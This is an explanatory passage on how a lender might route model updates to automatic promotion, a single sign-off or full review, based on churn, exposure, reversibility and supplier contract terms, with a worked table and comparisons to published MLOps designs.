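The lender can sometimes skip the accuracy test. An update can't reduce accuracy by more than the share of decisions it changes, so a refit that changes 0.4% of decisions is within the 0.5-point limit regardless of the repayment data. In the *Pay Only for Disagreement* experiments, which used a 1-point limit, 56% of tests on harmless updates finished this way, without anyone checking outcomes.

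The same experiments show why churn alone isn't enough. They covered 715 pairs of old and new classifiers and 11 kinds of update. Retraining with a new random seed, changing a hyperparameter or storing the weights less precisely typically changed no more than 0.05% of predictions. Halving the rank of the weights, another way to make a model smaller, changed 15% of predictions and lowered accuracy by 14 points. When the training data had wrong labels for 40% of the examples in a fifth of the classes, only 1.8% of predictions changed, but accuracy fell by 0.9 points. That update would stay within the lender's churn limit but break its accuracy limit, so a person would have to review it.

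Sign-off should allow a new version to go live, but it shouldn't make that version the new baseline for measuring later changes. Otherwise the model could change by 4% at a time, with an hour's scrutiny for each update, and never trigger a full review.

### How much harm could a fault do?

The last stage can move an update to a stricter route but not to a looser one. If it could do both, a team in a hurry would have a reason to argue that its update was easy to reverse.

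Exposure is the number of decisions an update would change before the next check on live results. With weekly checks, an update with 2% churn changes about 470 decisions before the first check. Suppose the lender moves an update up one route if its exposure exceeds 1,000 decisions. That takes churn above 4.3% with weekly checks, but only 1% with monthly checks, so a team that checks more often needs fewer reviews.

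To reverse an update, the lender has to restore the previous model and contact the people it wrongly refused. An update should therefore go to the next stricter level of review if the lender couldn't restore the previous model within a day or couldn't identify everyone affected.

Some changes don't show up in any of the measures, so once twelve months have passed since the last full review, the next update gets another regardless of its results. That review also gives the lender a new reference version. If a fault occurs, the lender can go back to the reference version with only a log entry, because reviewers have already approved it and waiting would prolong the harm.

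### Eleven changes at the lender

The table applies the procedure with weekly checks and invented but plausible measurements. Results not shown are within the limits for the stated route.

| Change | Effect compared with the reference version | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off raised from 90% to 92% | 6% of decisions change | Full review | Churn is over 5%, although the model is the same |
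| Cut-off raised from 90% to 90.1% | 0.3% change | Promote and log | Every result is within the limits |
| New intercept | 2.6% change, all of them new refusals | One signature | Churn is between 2% and 5% |
| First monthly refit after a review | 0.7% change | Promote and log | All parameters change, but every result is within the limits |
| Fifth monthly refit | 2.4% change, though only 0.6% since the fourth | One signature | Small changes have added up |
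| Refit after a recession | 9% change, and approvals of under-25s fall by 7 points | Full review | Churn and a group result are both over the limit |
| New credit-bureau feed | 0.4% change | Full review | The data source is new |
| New hyperparameter search | 3.5% change | One signature | Churn is between 2% and 5% |
| Approval scores also used to set interest rates | None | Full review | The purpose is new |
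| Prompt edit in the assistant that writes refusal letters | No wrong reasons in 200 test letters | One signature | The test is too small to rule out a 1% error rate |
| Supplier replaces the assistant's language model | Wrong reasons in 3 of 200 test letters, up from none | Full review | The model is new and makes more errors |

A rule based on retraining alone would get the first and fourth rows the wrong way round.

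The refit after a recession may well be correct, even though it changes so many decisions. The reviewer has to find out whether borrowers' circumstances have really changed or whether something else, such as paused payments recorded as paid, has distorted the data. In the meantime, the team could recalibrate the old model, which might need only a signature.

The prompt edit needs a different test because churn is not very useful for judging letters. If the team finds no errors in 200 letters, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 150 wrong letters in every 10,000. If software could compare each letter's stated reason with the one the lender recorded, the team could test 3,000 letters. If it found no errors in those, the upper bound would fall to 0.1%, and similar edits could then go live without a signature.

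The procedure should save a lot of reviewers' time. Suppose the lender makes 40 updates a year, of which 28 go live automatically, 8 need a signature and 4 need a full review. If a signature costs $100 and a full review costs $4,000, the total is $16,800, compared with $160,000 for reviewing all 40 in full. Neither figure includes the cost of delay.

### How would a team set its own limits?

Limits don't transfer well from one model to another. Most of the models in *Pay Only for Disagreement* were simple classifiers trained on top of a fixed network, which helps explain why routine retraining changed so few predictions. Some pairs of fine-tuned language models, however, disagreed on as many as 31% of cases. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), the sales-forecasting design, declines to recommend a universal limit. It says that the right choice depends on past variation, how late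 the data arrive and the consequences of failure, and that teams should check how many false alerts a limit produces.

The lender could base its lower churn limit on how much decisions vary by chance between ordinary refits. If 19 out of 20 refits on resamples of the same data change fewer than 1.8% of decisions, a limit of 2% will rarely trigger sign-off because of random noise alone.

The upper limit should depend on how much harm an update could do. Under the earlier cost assumptions, a full review of a refit pays for itself if a harmful update would cost more than $900,000. If a harmful update costs the lender and its applicants an average of $180 per changed decision, the total reaches $900,000 at 5,000 changed decisions, or 5% of a month's applications. A team that estimated the cost at $900 per changed decision would set the limit at 1%.

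A limit should be based on the size of a change as well as its statistical significance. *ChequeMark*, the bank fraud proposal, suggests a retraining alert when a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, gives p < 0.01 for an important input. With 100,000 applications in each of two months, that test would raise an alert if the share of applicants below some income level differed by about 0.7 percentage points, so the lender would probably get alerts most months.

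It also matters which version the limit is measured against. *OmniPilot* (2026), a system that predicts how fast language models will run on different hardware, promotes a refitted model if its error is no more than 0.5 points above the current version's. In one promotion, the error rose from 5.89% to 6.19%, possibly because the new data covered a wider range of workloads. Ten increases of that size would take the error to about 8.9% without breaking the rule. *The Frontier Must Grow* avoids this by testing each candidate on the test sets of all earlier releases and allowing a drop of at most 5 points on any of them.

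The team should set its limits before it sees any results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, calls choosing them afterwards "a reward hack on yourself" and recommends having software apply them. Ghifiardi and Rachman rejected their shorter prompt under a limit they had set in advance, which allowed a net loss of at most one case on advice quality. The lender should also check its limits against past updates, as the PRA suggested to insurers.

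### When a supplier makes the update

The lender can apply the procedure to its supplier's language model only if it can test the new version before the supplier withdraws the old one. That depends on the contract, and US federal purchasing guidance offers some possible terms.

In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires contracts that let agencies test AI systems regularly, for example every quarter. Agencies must choose their own data for independent tests, and the supplier should not be able to see it. OMB also encourages agencies to make suppliers meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or roll it back if it falls short. Agencies should consider asking for notice of new AI features.

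The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, drafted more specific terms in early 2026. Its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require a contractor to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to a replacement model before withdrawing the old one. The overlap would last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Fifteen days would be enough for the lender to run its test letters and complete a five-day review.

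However, the draft doesn't define "major" or "minor", so a contractor could shorten the overlap by calling a change minor. The contractor would also have seven days from identifying a change that materially increases bias or weakens safeguards to report it, and the government might already be using the new version before it gets the report. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), GSA proposed a revised clause in June that focuses on large language models, so these periods may change.

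None of this guidance specifies the performance standards. Lugo and Davis (2026) traced a hypothetical AI targeting system through the US military's rules for buying software in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* They found that the rules, even combined with OMB's guidance, only partly specified how to detect drift, when to retrain and what performance to require. A single analyst made these judgments, so another might have judged some points differently.

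### How published designs divide the work

Several published designs leave more decisions to people than the lender's procedure does. In Kazemzadeh and Naderi's design, reviewers compare every retrained model with the current one and a simple fallback, check for worse performance in important segments and at different forecast lengths, and record any conditions on its release. At the lender, reviewers would have to decide on all twelve monthly refits, including those that change very little.

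Ghifiardi and Rachman also require human approval for every release, but automate the earlier steps. A candidate has to pass fixed checks on safety and reliability before its quality scores count. A review board then decides whether to promote it, offer it as an option or reject it. No board member may be the only reviewer of their own research. Users can switch off an optional version, which makes mistakes easier to reverse. This could work for an assistant used by the lender's staff, but not for the loan-scoring model, because applicants can't choose which model scores them.

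Their process starts with the easiest and most reversible change, such as a prompt edit before new weights. When repayment rates fall, the lender could likewise try a new intercept first and refit the model only if that didn't restore its performance. A new intercept can't change the order in which applicants are ranked, so the person signing off would have less to check.

The closest match to the lender's procedure comes from the software company FlowX.AI. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a document classifier that retrains on a schedule or after drift. Users name the critical categories in which the model must not get worse. Software promotes a retrained model if it is accurate enough overall and does no worse in those categories or on a fixed set of examples kept out of training. Otherwise, the model is held for a person to review.

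This design's default is risky because a user who names no critical categories gets a gate that promotes any model that finishes training. The lender would make the equivalent mistake if it left the list of groups empty.

The researchers tested the gate on three candidates. It passed two that had improved and blocked one trained on data in which they had mislabelled 60% of the critical category. That candidate's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.609 to 0.345. Almost any test would have caught such a large drop, so the result is weak evidence that the gate would catch subtler faults.

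Other designs set the level of scrutiny by the risk of the model instead of the effect of the change. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes one that requires fairness tests and human approval for high-risk models and lighter checks for the rest. The two approaches work well together. For example, the lender could use the limits above for its scoring model and looser ones for a model that sorts incoming post.

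There is very little evidence on how well any of these designs works in practice. Ghifiardi and Rachman haven't run their process, Kazemzadeh and Naderi tested their prototype only on synthetic data, and bank staff haven't deployed the retraining pipeline they describe in *ChequeMark*. *AutoLR* (2026) has records from a working recommendation system, in which software runs the routine experiments and people decide what goes into production. But the models, tasks and software all changed over the same period, so the records can't show what difference the human decisions made.

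The lender will therefore have to collect its own evidence by recording each update's route and any fault that appears later. This will take time, because even if none of the 28 updates promoted automatically in the first year proved faulty, the true fault rate on that route could still be as high as 10%.
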